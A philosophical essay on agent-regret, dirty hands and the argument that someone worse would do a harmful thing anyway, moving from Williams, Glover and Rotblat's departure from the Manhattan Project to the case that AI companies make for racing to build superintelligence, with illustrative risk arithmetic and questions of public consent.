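In his essay "Moral Luck", Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who sees the accident will regret that the child died. The driver will also regret having killed her, a regret nobody else can have. Williams called this agent-regret. The driver may want to do something for the family himself, even if his insurance has already paid them. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they might think less of him if he agreed too quickly.

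Williams thought people can also feel agent-regret about something they did on purpose, even if they don't wish they had done otherwise. The rescuer who turns the trolley can be sorry for the rest of his life that he killed the workman and still be sure that he should have turned it. His regret doesn't show that he wronged the workman, because the lorry driver feels the same regret after a pure accident, and most people would say that the driver wronged nobody.

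Guilt seems to be better evidence, because a person who feels guilty thinks he has done something wrong. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, argued that good politicians sometimes ought to feel guilty for acts they were right to choose, and he called this the problem of dirty hands. In one example, a decent candidate can win an election only by promising public contracts to a corrupt local party boss. In another, a leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in a city's apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order and still be guilty of a moral crime. Voters can recognise a good politician in this position because he does not pretend to be innocent.

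Tillyris points out in *Dirty Hands and Suffering* that Walzer expected the problem of dirty hands to arise "systematically and frequently" in politics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Walzer later set a much higher threshold for a leader to override deep moral constraints. In his original article, saving hundreds of people was enough, but in his later writing on "supreme emergency" he required a threat to a whole people or its way of life.

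Walzer also wanted the guilty leader to suffer some penalty. He admired the revolutionaries in a play by Albert Camus who kill for their cause and then accept execution. But he saw that political leaders rarely face anyone with the authority to set a penance for an act the public wanted.

The usual reply is that the leader's guilt is understandable but mistaken. Parents teach children to feel terrible about cruelty, and teaching them anything weaker would be dangerous. A leader raised this way will feel guilty about ordering torture even when he has done the right thing, just as someone taught never to waste food may feel guilty about throwing away rotten meat. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a view of this kind. The guilt is still useful because it makes the leader less likely to give the order again without good reason.

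Walzer answered that guilt is useful in this way only to someone who believes he is guilty. A leader who accepts Hare's explanation has a reason to dismiss the feeling. This makes the explanation hard to live by, but it doesn't show that the explanation is false.

A better test is a leader who dies a week after giving the order and will never have to make such a choice again. If he felt nothing about the man he had tortured, most people would think something was missing, and usefulness can't explain why. But what is missing may be compassion or agent-regret rather than guilt. To show that he ought to feel guilt, we would first have to show that he breached a duty to the prisoner. That might be difficult if the prisoner planted the bombs and so made himself liable to some harm, and much easier in the case of the workman. Gardner and Thomson offer independent arguments that such a duty survives.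 If they are right, the rescuer's guilt is fitting as long as he feels it about what he did to the workman and does not conclude that he should have let the five die.

### What to ask of a defender

The table applies to the hiker, the ship's crew, the rescuer and others who were justified in harming someone who was not liable. The middle column lists what anyone could ask of them, even someone who thinks a justified act wrongs nobody.

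| What the defender may owe | On every view | Only if a wrong remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prior warning | A warning that could help the victim avoid or reduce the harm | A warning out of respect for the victim, even if it can't reduce the harm |
| The least harmful means | The mildest means that would work well enough, and an end to the harm once the danger has passed | Nothing more |
| Explanation | Enough information for others to check that the plea is true | A personal answer to the victim |
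| Apology | An expression of sorrow about the harm | An acknowledgement of having acted against the victim's right |
| Repair | The help that anyone in a position to give it should give | Amends from the defender himself, even where money can't restore the loss |
| Changed conditions | Reasonable steps to avoid needing the plea again | A commitment to the victim to take those steps |

Whether someone owes payment for lost property does not clearly depend on whether the harm was a wrong. Feinberg thinks the hiker owes payment because he infringed a right, while on the price account he owes it even though he did no wrong. Christie thinks someone who destroys property to save a life does not owe payment.

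Whether a defender can give a warning depends mostly on how much time there is. The rescuer may have a second to shout. A developer who plans for years to build something dangerous can tell the people it will put at risk and listen to their objections while there is still time to change the plan.

The hiker should leave a note with his name and address. An owner who arrives in spring to find a broken window and no furniture can't tell whether whoever broke in was freezing or drunk. Only he knows, so he should explain even if he did nothing wrong. If he also infringed her right, he owes the explanation to her, so telling the police would not be enough.

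If a harmful act was justified, "I'm sorry, I shouldn't have done it" would be false, but "I'm sorry I did this to you" may be true. Those who think that a wrong remains will take the second apology as more than sympathy. The International Law Commission's articles reflect the difference between these apologies, since they list a formal apology only among the possible remedies for a wrongful act.

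The last item matters most when the same emergency is likely to recur. If the hiker goes back every winter without checking the forecast and breaks into the cabin each time, his plea weakens, because he could have stayed at home or brought a tent. He would owe this care even if the owner had forgiven him for the first window. He can't make up for neglecting it by offering to pay in advance, just as the owner of the *Reynolds* could not have bought the right to batter the dock on a night when a tug was available.

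## The argument that someone worse would do it anyway

If the hiker who broke into the cabin had stayed at home, nobody would have done the damage. An arms dealer may be able to say that the harm he contributes to would happen without him. If he turns down an order for rifles, a competitor will fill it the same afternoon and perhaps sell the buyer landmines as well, so he concludes that he may as well take the order.

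According to the replacement argument, a person may do a harmful thing because someone else would otherwise do it, or do it more harmfully. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If I refuse to do this, someone else will do it.
2. The result will then be at least as bad as if I had done it.
3. An act is permissible if refusing would lead to a result at least as bad.
4. So I may do it.

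The dealer could mean two things by the second premise. One is the no-difference argument, that his refusal would change nothing because the same rifles would reach the same buyer. The other is the improvement argument, that taking the order makes things better because he will leave out the landmines. People often slide from one into the other, but the two need different evidence.

The no-difference argument only removes an objection to selling the rifles. The dealer's reason for selling them has to come from somewhere else, usually the money. The improvement argument does give him a reason, but it is a plea of necessity, so he has to show that nothing milder, such as reporting the competitor to the authorities, would have kept the landmines from the buyer. He also has to do what he said he would, so the plea fails if the buyer insists on landmines and he ships them.

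Both arguments have an advantage over the rescuer's defence in the trolley case. The workman would have lived if the rescuer had done nothing, but the dealer can say that the people his rifles kill would have died anyway, so he made nobody worse off. His critics have to show that he is wrong about the consequences, or that consequences aren't all that matters.

### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, tested the argument on George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides, and that the post will otherwise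 go to a man with no scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. He admits that he made the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

In a companion example, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim kills the other one himself. If Jim declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty.

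Williams thinks utilitarians would find it obvious that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. He doubts that this could be the right answer for George. He accepts that it may be right for Jim to shoot, but not that this is obvious.

Williams traces the utilitarian answers to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, on which people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On this doctrine, it doesn't matter whether weapons come from George's research or his rival's. Williams objects that each person is "specially responsible for what he does". If Jim refuses, the villagers' deaths are in one sense an outcome of his refusal, but he doesn't make Pedro shoot. If the captain told Jim that his refusal left no alternative, the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". This is uncomfortable for George too, because his rival's zeal may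 give him a reason to take the job but doesn't force him to, and he would be responsible for any research he did there.

A utilitarian might accuse Jim of squeamishly letting nineteen people die to spare his own feelings. Williams answers that Jim's reluctance expresses his belief that killing the man would be wrong, and that Jim doesn't see it as an unpleasant feeling to be weighed against nineteen lives. Calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false. Williams thinks that a person who learned to treat all his moral reactions as mere feelings would lose his integrity in the most literal sense.

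Jim has a much better case for going along than George does. He would save nineteen people immediately, and the villagers are begging him to accept. George could save people only by achieving less than his rival would have over many years, and nobody could count the weapons he had failed to invent. The people those weapons might kill haven't asked him to do anything. Williams also concedes that examples like George's arbitrarily cut off other options. In real life, George might find work outside chemistry or tell a newspaper what the laboratory was doing.

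### Whether one person makes a difference

Jonathan Glover defends the view that results decide what people should do in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). *Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2021) summarises his position as the view that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference. But Glover thinks people claim to make no difference far too easily. He notes that if "someone else will do it" were a good enough defence, it would cover almost any evil, because someone will always take a job as a hired killer or a torturer.

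Glover distinguishes this defence from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They have moral doubts before their next raid, so this time each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. He concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, even if nobody could notice that fraction.

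This is a good answer to an engineer who says that his company employs thousands of people and that his own work adds almost nothing to the danger. It doesn't answer the replacement argument, because another chemist does George's share if George stays at home, whereas a bandit who stays at home leaves the villagers with a hundred more beans.

Another common response is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how we describe the act. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But George would be taking a job that an equally qualified person would take if he refused, and if everyone in exactly that position accepted, no extra weapons would be made. One could insist on the simpler description, but applying the test that way can lead to disaster. A country might disarm alone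 because it would be good if every country disarmed, and its enemies might then destroy it.

Lyons's point helps George less than it seems to. George's claim that someone else will take the job is true only because enough other chemists are willing to take it. If they all refused, the laboratory would have no staff, but George can't refuse on their behalf.

Glover finds the side effects of refusing more promising. If George refuses, he can look for work that does some good, which the other candidates may not care about. A refusal on principle would also make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, whereas a disappointed rival would only complain about the shortage of jobs. And George could campaign against the laboratory without seeming hypocritical.

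Taking the job to slow the research down also has drawbacks. George would have to deceive his employer every day, working just hard enough to avoid dismissal. Glover doubts that people can confine that kind of dishonesty to one part of their lives. George might also come to despise himself, and Glover thinks people need some self-respect to behave well. Someone who makes the improvement argument and counts only the effect on the research leaves these drawbacks out.

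Some side effects build on themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Similarly, one resignation from a laboratory might make the next one easier, while each new recruit makes the work seem more normal. Nobody can predict when a spiral will start or how far it will go, but that isn't a reason to ignore it.

Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough to rule out taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects has little influence to lose, and Glover's view might allow him to take it. Williams makes a similar point about George, whose position isn't public enough to set a precedent. The head of an AI company has a much more public role.

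A critic might worry that people who accepted Glover's view would use it badly, since most of them don't calculate carefully and tend to favour themselves. Glover replies that a morality can consistently require someone to practise it in secret, which resembles the soundproof chambers that Dan-Cohen imagined. A company that announces the argument to the world can't keep it secret in this way.

### Complicity and clean hands

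One can also reject the premise that only results matter, because a person may be responsible for taking part in a wrong that would have happened without him. If 110 people drown a man by pouring water into his bathtub, each of them has helped to drown him, even though he would have drowned without any one person's water.

Katz makes a similar argument about people who buy goods from companies that do serious wrong. One purchase may not change what the company does, but Katz argues that it still contributes causally to the wrong, and that this can make the buyer complicit. Katz accepts that this leaves open the deeper question of why the buyer should avoid complicity when her contribution is so small.

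George's contribution might not be small. If he designs a nerve agent, he has helped to make it, even though someone else was waiting to do so. Its victims could say to him what the workman says to the rescuer, "You did it to me." That would be true even if, as George might reply, they would have been no better off had he refused.

Glover discusses this line of thought as the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a brave man's simple step is to take no part in the lie, so that even if it comes into the world and rules it, it does not do so through him. Glover thinks this can become selfish. He recalls the wicked old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* whose only good deed was to give a beggar an onion. Her guardian angel uses the onion to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold to escape too, she kicks them away, shouting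 that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover suggests that someone who lets nineteen villagers die to keep his hands clean is making the same mistake.

He also thinks people confuse judging an act with judging the person who does it. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, we would see an admirable trait that influenced him too strongly. We would admire him less if he said he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and wanted to preserve his integrity, even though nineteen more people would die.

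Glover's criticism is more convincing about Jim than about George, whose refusal might only speed up some research. The most plausible view is that complicity counts against an act, but a large enough improvement in the outcome can outweigh it. On that view, Jim may shoot, and George should usually turn down the job. The no-difference argument would fail whenever taking part is itself a wrong, because an outcome that is the same either way can't outweigh the complicity, and the agent would have only private reasons for taking part, such as his salary.

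### The German bomb

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb had a more serious reason for their work than George has. The physicist Joseph Rotblat later described losing his. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller 2005) quotes a 1985 article in which Rotblat wrote that he had convinced himself the only way to stop Germany from using an atomic bomb was for the Allies to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never intended anyone to use it, not even against the Germans.

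In the replacement argument, George would do the research instead of his rival, whereas an Allied bomb would be built in addition to a German one and was meant to keep the Germans from using theirs. But Rotblat's reason, like George's, depended on what someone worse was about to do.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt this betrayed an ally. The physicist Niels Bohr was also telling him that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. Meanwhile, it looked more and more likely that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready. Rotblat reasoned that if the Americans needed so long, the Germans were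 unlikely to build one first.

Rotblat went on working all the same because, as he explains in a passage from the book *Joseph Rotblat*, he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and he asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented much of it, but the chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

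Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb. Many others had joined mainly because they feared a German bomb, and Rotblat asked why they stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

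Of these reasons, only the one about Japan could have justified continuing the work. Curiosity was no justification, and fear for one's career was at best an excuse. The argument about Japan was new and needed its own evidence. Rotblat had wanted a bomb so that nobody would use one, but this argument depended on the Americans dropping it. Anyone who relied on it had to ask whether the war could end quickly in some other way. Some scientists did raise moral questions before the bombing, including a committee in Chicago under James Franck, which studied the consequences of using the bomb and sent a report to the Secretary of War in June 1945.

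The no-difference argument applied to Rotblat too. The project carried on without him, and because he hid his reasons, his departure could set little example at the time. But leaving freed him for other work. He moved into medical physics, helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed the nuclear danger, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. In his 1985 article he said he couldn't guarantee that he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

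Greenawalt and Hurd would disagree about Rotblat's work before the end of 1944, because the danger of a German bomb was smaller than he had good reason to believe. Under either theory, nobody could use that danger as a defense after learning that there wasn't going to be a German bomb.

### How AI developers make the argument

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, emailed Elon Musk about AI. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first."

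Altman suggested that Y Combinator might start "a Manhattan Project for AI". In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed that the technology should belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, while the people working on it would receive start-up-like pay. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation," according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. Internal Tech Emails lists the email among the documents in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

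Altman's claim that nobody could stop AI supports at most a no-difference argument. To show that someone other than Google should build it first, he also needed a reason to think they would do it better. He offered the nonprofit structure as part of that reason. Musk worried more specifically that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, could use artificial general intelligence to create a dictatorship.

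Anthropic openly makes the improvement argument in *Claude's Constitution*, its January 2026 statement of how it wants its AI model Claude to think and behave. Askell and Carlsmith call the company's strategy a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others who care less about safety.

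Anthropic also writes that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It says that competition, a lack of time and immature science affect what it does, but adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." This is close to Williams's point about George, since the company doesn't claim that its rivals have left it no alternative.

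The constitution also contains a conditional apology to Claude. If Claude's interests matter morally and these conditions harm it, Anthropic apologises for any of that harm to which it contributes unnecessarily. Someone who thinks justified harms leave a moral remainder would want Anthropic to apologise for the necessary harm as well. The apology is also addressed only to Claude, the document's main intended reader, although Askell and Carlsmith say the same conditions affect how well Anthropic can do right by the rest of the world.

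The bet depends on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends this premise by calling the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he can't see how anyone could persuade them to stop when there is no real way to enforce an agreement. He also thinks the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computing power.

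Amodei does think a slight slowdown is possible. Democracies could deny authoritarian countries chips and chip-making equipment, and use the few years gained to build AI more carefully, under common legal rules for their own companies. So his claim that AI is inevitable rests less on the simple recipe than on a political forecast. Governments can withhold computing power, and he wants them to withhold it from some countries. He may be right that those countries would never agree to stop, but that forecast can change as the evidence of danger does. Amodei expects that much stronger measures may eventually be warranted.

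Even if he is right, "nearly as fast" mainly shows that Anthropic couldn't delay powerful AI for long by withdrawing. To show that its participation improves the outcome, the company needs evidence about how its conduct differs from its rivals' and how it affects those rivals.

Joe Carlsmith wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) when he was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He believes the technology such companies are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He doesn't think its medical, economic or other direct benefits currently justify anyone in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human beings. In his view, the only viable justifications "appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways instead". He adds that some versions of this argument are bad, such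 as saying that others will build it anyway and one would like to be part of the action.

If the only justification for a harmful act is that someone else would do it, the best solution is to make sure nobody does. Carlsmith supports coordinated, enforced limits on AI development until people understand much better how to make superintelligence safe. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. But he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own.

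One might object that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none raced. Perhaps Anthropic should therefore act as it wants every company to act. Carlsmith answers that some competitors seem determined to race regardless of what anyone else does, so Anthropic wouldn't change their behaviour by holding back. His answer has the same basis as Glover's warning about disarming alone.

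Carlsmith treats his own job as a separate question. An employee usually strengthens whatever an organisation is already doing, so working for a harmful one will normally do harm, but one person's work can sometimes push the other way. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He believes this partly because he feels worse about the state of AI when he imagines it without Anthropic. He points out that this comparison should include what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, which Glover would count among the side effects.

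If Carlsmith is right, the justification for building superintelligence could lapse, as Rotblat's reason for building the bomb did. Anthropic would have no justification for going ahead if the world could reliably stop everyone else. Carlsmith thinks the company may even at some point have to drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite its commercial and institutional momentum. Askell and Carlsmith describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research and gives the company influence. They may be right, but commercial success also gives people a reason to carry on after the original reason has gone, as curiosity did at Los Alamos. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore say in advance what evidence would make it stop.

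### When others have already broken the rule

Someone who accepts that dangerous AI is coming may still think it is wrong to help build it. In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks when a moral rule, or "deontological bar", should stop people from doing what they expect to have the best results. His model is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Far more people think they can predict that killing a bad leader would save thousands of lives than really can, so the only stable arrangement is for everyone to refrain, including the few who are right.

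Alexander applies this to a dispute among people who worry about AI. Some want to help the least irresponsible companies win the race, while others want to pause or ban AI research and suspect it is wrong to support any of these companies. If one company's product has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and another's has an 80% chance, supporting the second can feel like endorsing evil. He mentions a Twitter poll on whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they thought they could get away with being only 90% as brutal as their average coworker.

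A rule that gives the right answer in every case is hard to find. If people had to act as they would want everyone to act, Ukraine would have to abolish its army. Another option is to forbid people only from being the first to break a rule that generally works. That would let Ukraine keep its army, but would also let a blogger spread misinformation for a good cause, since there is no working rule against mild misinformation online.

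Alexander's best proposal is that people shouldn't do something that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that "you'd be playing cooperate while your enemy plays defect". Ukraine can keep its army because its enemy would keep an army too. The blogger still shouldn't spread misinformation, because other bloggers who do so aren't acting against him in particular, and he won't automatically lose if he stays honest.

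Alexander argues that any norm against supporting AI companies has clearly broken down, since the companies have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. He also sees no group that is refusing to support the worst companies and would be betrayed by people who support the best. He concludes that people who work with the safer companies aren't violating such a norm. But he notices that the same reasoning would justify taking a job as a slightly less brutal camp guard. He thinks refusing that job requires acting as if everyone would follow the rule against taking it, even though they won't. If people must act that way, it is hard to explain why Ukraine may keep its army.

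His best proposal may handle the guard better than he suggests. Someone who refuses the post doesn't lose to an enemy who takes it, so, like the blogger, he can't say that anyone would exploit his restraint. The guard could answer that the prisoners would lose, because they would get a crueller guard. But if losses to other people count, the exception covers both the guard and a developer who wants to protect the public from a rival. We then have to distinguish the two by what each takes part in. The guard joins an institution whose purpose is to wrong its prisoners, while the developer exposes people to a risk that it hopes will never materialise.

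One reply to Alexander makes the bar depend on what the person believes. Nobody thinks it is wrong to support a company that uses AI to find homes for stray dogs, because the supposed bar concerns only companies that may cause extreme harm. On this view, it applies only to supporters who believe the company may cause such harm. Similarly, a guest who accidentally knocks over a vase hasn't broken the rules of the house, as he would have by smashing it on purpose. If a supporter sincerely thinks a company's AI is safe, critics should argue with him about the risk instead of accusing him of crossing the bar.

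This helps explain why the guard's case is easier, since he knows what the camp is for. It doesn't help Carlsmith, who believes the danger is grave. Oddly, it also holds developers who worry about the risk to a stricter rule than those who have never thought about it. Hurd's view of mistaken defenders seems better here. A sincere mistake may reduce the developer's blame, but the people the developer endangers keep their right not to face that risk without good reason.

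## Whether building dangerous AI can count as defence of others

On 8 September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed with him. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

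Hubinger did not resign. Someone who shares his fears and keeps building AI needs a reason. The usual one, that people would be in more danger if careful developers stayed out, is a plea of defence of others.

Other prominent people have given similar figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Nobody has measured these risks, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out that many serious researchers put them far lower. Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so a wish to raise the company's value, which some critics suspect is behind the companies' warnings, doesn't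 explain his.

These figures can't support the plea by themselves, because they cover AI as a whole, whoever builds it. A developer also has to show how much worse things would be if it weren't building AI.

### What joining the race does to the risk

Suppose a rival is about to build superintelligence, and that if it works alone there is a 30% risk of catastrophe. Call this risk *b*. A newcomer could build the same thing with a risk *a* of 15%, and its probability *q* of getting there first is 0.4. By racing, however, it makes everyone hurry, which adds *r* to the risk whoever wins. (All these numbers are invented.) If whoever is first settles the outcome, the total risk once the newcomer has joined is

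*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* + *r*

With these figures, the total risk if the newcomer joins is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30% + *r*, or 24% + *r*. Joining lowers the total only if *r* is less than *q*(*b* − *a*), which here is 6 percentage points. If racing adds 4 points, the risk falls from 30% to 28%. If it adds 8 points, the risk rises to 32%, even though the newcomer is twice as safe as its rival.

The limit changes a good deal with the other assumptions.

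| Change to the example | Most that racing may add |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| The newcomer's own risk is 25%, not 15% | 2 points |
| The newcomer takes its chance of winning from a rival whose risk is 18% | 1.2 points |
| The rival copies the newcomer's safeguards, which cut its risk to 25% | 9 points |

A newcomer can easily overestimate how careful it is. If two companies each believe that they pose the 15% risk and the other poses the 30% risk, both will race, and at least one of them is wrong. A newcomer may also compare itself with the most reckless developer when it is actually taking staff, money and customers from the next most careful one.

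Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, emphasises the effect on rivals. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that a leading company can invent cheap safety measures for others to adopt, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather evidence about what AI can do. He is not neutral, because he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, its co-founder and president.

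The least certain number is *r*, because nobody can observe how fast the rival would have gone without competition. It may also grow over time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser safety commitments speed up development, which then encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

*Principles for the AGI Race*, by the former OpenAI alignment researcher William Saunders, proposes that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Saunders thinks that benefits 1.1 times as large as the costs would not be enough, because the calculation could easily be wrong, but that benefits ten times as large might be. By the tenfold standard, the newcomer would have to show that racing adds no more than about 0.6 points. But staying out is also dangerous if the rival is as reckless as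 the newcomer believes. If racing added 3 points, a newcomer that followed Saunders would leave everyone facing a 30% risk when it could have reduced the risk to 27%. His margin makes more sense as protection against the newcomer's bias than as a rule for someone who knew the true figures.

### When several systems are dangerous

The formula assumes that the first company to succeed determines what happens to everyone. That might be true if the first superintelligence could prevent others from appearing or protect people from them. But several companies' most powerful systems are already in use at the same time, and being first has not stopped other companies from following.

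If both companies finish their systems, and each system could cause a catastrophe independently of the other, people are safe only if neither system does. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%, so the total risk is 40.5%. The newcomer therefore adds 10.5 points to the rival's 30%, even if its arrival makes nobody hurry. To leave people safer, it would have to cut the rival's risk from 30% to below about 17.6%.

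The two risks are unlikely to be entirely independent, since both companies may use similar methods and make the same mistakes. If the newcomer's system could fail only in circumstances where the rival's failed too, the total risk would stay at 30%. A total between 30% and 40.5% is more plausible, but joining doesn't make people safer anywhere in that range unless it also reduces the risk the rival poses.

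Which calculation applies depends on the kind of danger. If a superintelligence might seize control, it could matter a great deal who builds the first one. But one company's safeguards do little to stop criminals who might use AI to design a biological weapon, because they can use another company's model. A developer that cites both dangers therefore can't address both by getting there first. Karnofsky suggests that responsible companies might use their own AI systems to detect and stop dangerous ones. If that works, it would reduce the risk the rival poses, but the newcomer would have to show that it reduces it enough.

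### Whether the people at risk also benefit

The newcomer needs a lesser-evil justification, because its system endangers the public as well as its rival. Even if a reckless rival were liable to a great deal of harm, the public would not be.

Liability might justify action against the rival itself. Saunders mentions that saboteurs in occupied Norway disrupted the production of heavy water, which Germany could have used to build an atomic bomb. He wouldn't condone similar sabotage of AI projects today, or by anyone except a government, but he thinks it could in some circumstances be better than a dangerous race.

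A lesser-evil justification normally requires more than a small improvement in the total. In the example, the newcomer prevents 12 points of risk from the rival (0.4 × 30%) but causes 6 points itself (0.4 × 15%), plus *r*. If doing harm to innocent people counts twice as much as preventing it, the two sides are equal before we include *r*. If it counts three times as much, which was the illustrative weight given to a bystander's death, joining is wrong even if racing adds no risk.

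The developer can reply that this weighting is meant for cases in which one person suffers to save others. The workman on the side track gains nothing from the rescue, but the rival endangers everyone on Earth, so everyone gains if joining reduces each person's risk from 30% to 28%. They are like townspeople whom an army bombs to save them from a militia.

This reply is the developer's best argument about who bears the risk, and it gives some reason to use a weight closer to one. But it works only if the figures are right, because if *r* is more than 6 points, the developer has increased the risk to the people it meant to protect.

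### Whether the public has accepted the risk

Employees and investors choose to take part in building AI, and customers choose to use it, but subscribing to a chatbot doesn't mean agreeing to risk extinction. Axios pointed out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Passengers can also refuse to board a plane. Axios described the panic of September 2026 as the reaction of millions of people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Those people can't have accepted the risk before they heard of it.

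A developer might answer that nobody has consented to the rival's risk either, and that asking eight billion people would take too long. That would be a good answer in an emergency lasting minutes or days. But developers have had years to tell the public what they fear, and governments had procedures for weighing such risks long before that.

Opinion polls could show whether people object, but the results would depend on the question. Suppose 70% of people told a pollster that no company should build superintelligence until it is safe. That would count against every developer, but the newcomer claims that its rival will go ahead whatever the public wants. A pollster testing that defence would have to ask, "If another company is going to take a 30% risk with your life, do you want a more careful company to race it, even though the race may add to the risk?" Someone could consistently answer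 yes to this and still agree that no company should build superintelligence until it is safe. Answers would also depend on the risk figures in the question, many of which come from the developers.

Even a favourable poll would not amount to consent, because a majority can't accept a risk of death on behalf of people who refuse it. Polls are more useful as evidence about the alternatives to building dangerous AI. If most people in the countries with leading developers want an enforced halt, a developer that calls a halt politically impossible has to explain why governments would keep ignoring that majority.

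Election results are even weaker evidence of consent. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, the American midterm elections of November 2026 favoured candidates who support AI regulation. But voters choose candidates for many reasons, and Axios noted that Americans were already becoming unhappy with AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. People in other countries face the same risk and had no vote.

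### Whether a milder option would work

Carlsmith thinks that some of Anthropic's competitors would race whatever it did. Karnofsky goes further and denies that the race is a coordination problem. He told Wiblin that too many developers don't believe in the risks, or don't care about them, and simply want to win. He thinks they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would be more likely to win and could recruit more easily. He estimates that even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, the result would be "a slight slowing down".

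If he is right, a careful company would achieve little by quietly closing, and the necessity condition doesn't require it to close. But the table lists four other alternatives to racing, with the best case for and against each.

| Option | For it | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave and campaign | Insiders who give up money are believable | The company loses its influence on how others build AI |
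| Pause alone | It would show that the company means its warnings | Rivals may carry on, and the public may not believe the alarm |
| Build only less dangerous systems | It keeps most of the benefits of AI | Rivals may still build the dangerous kind |
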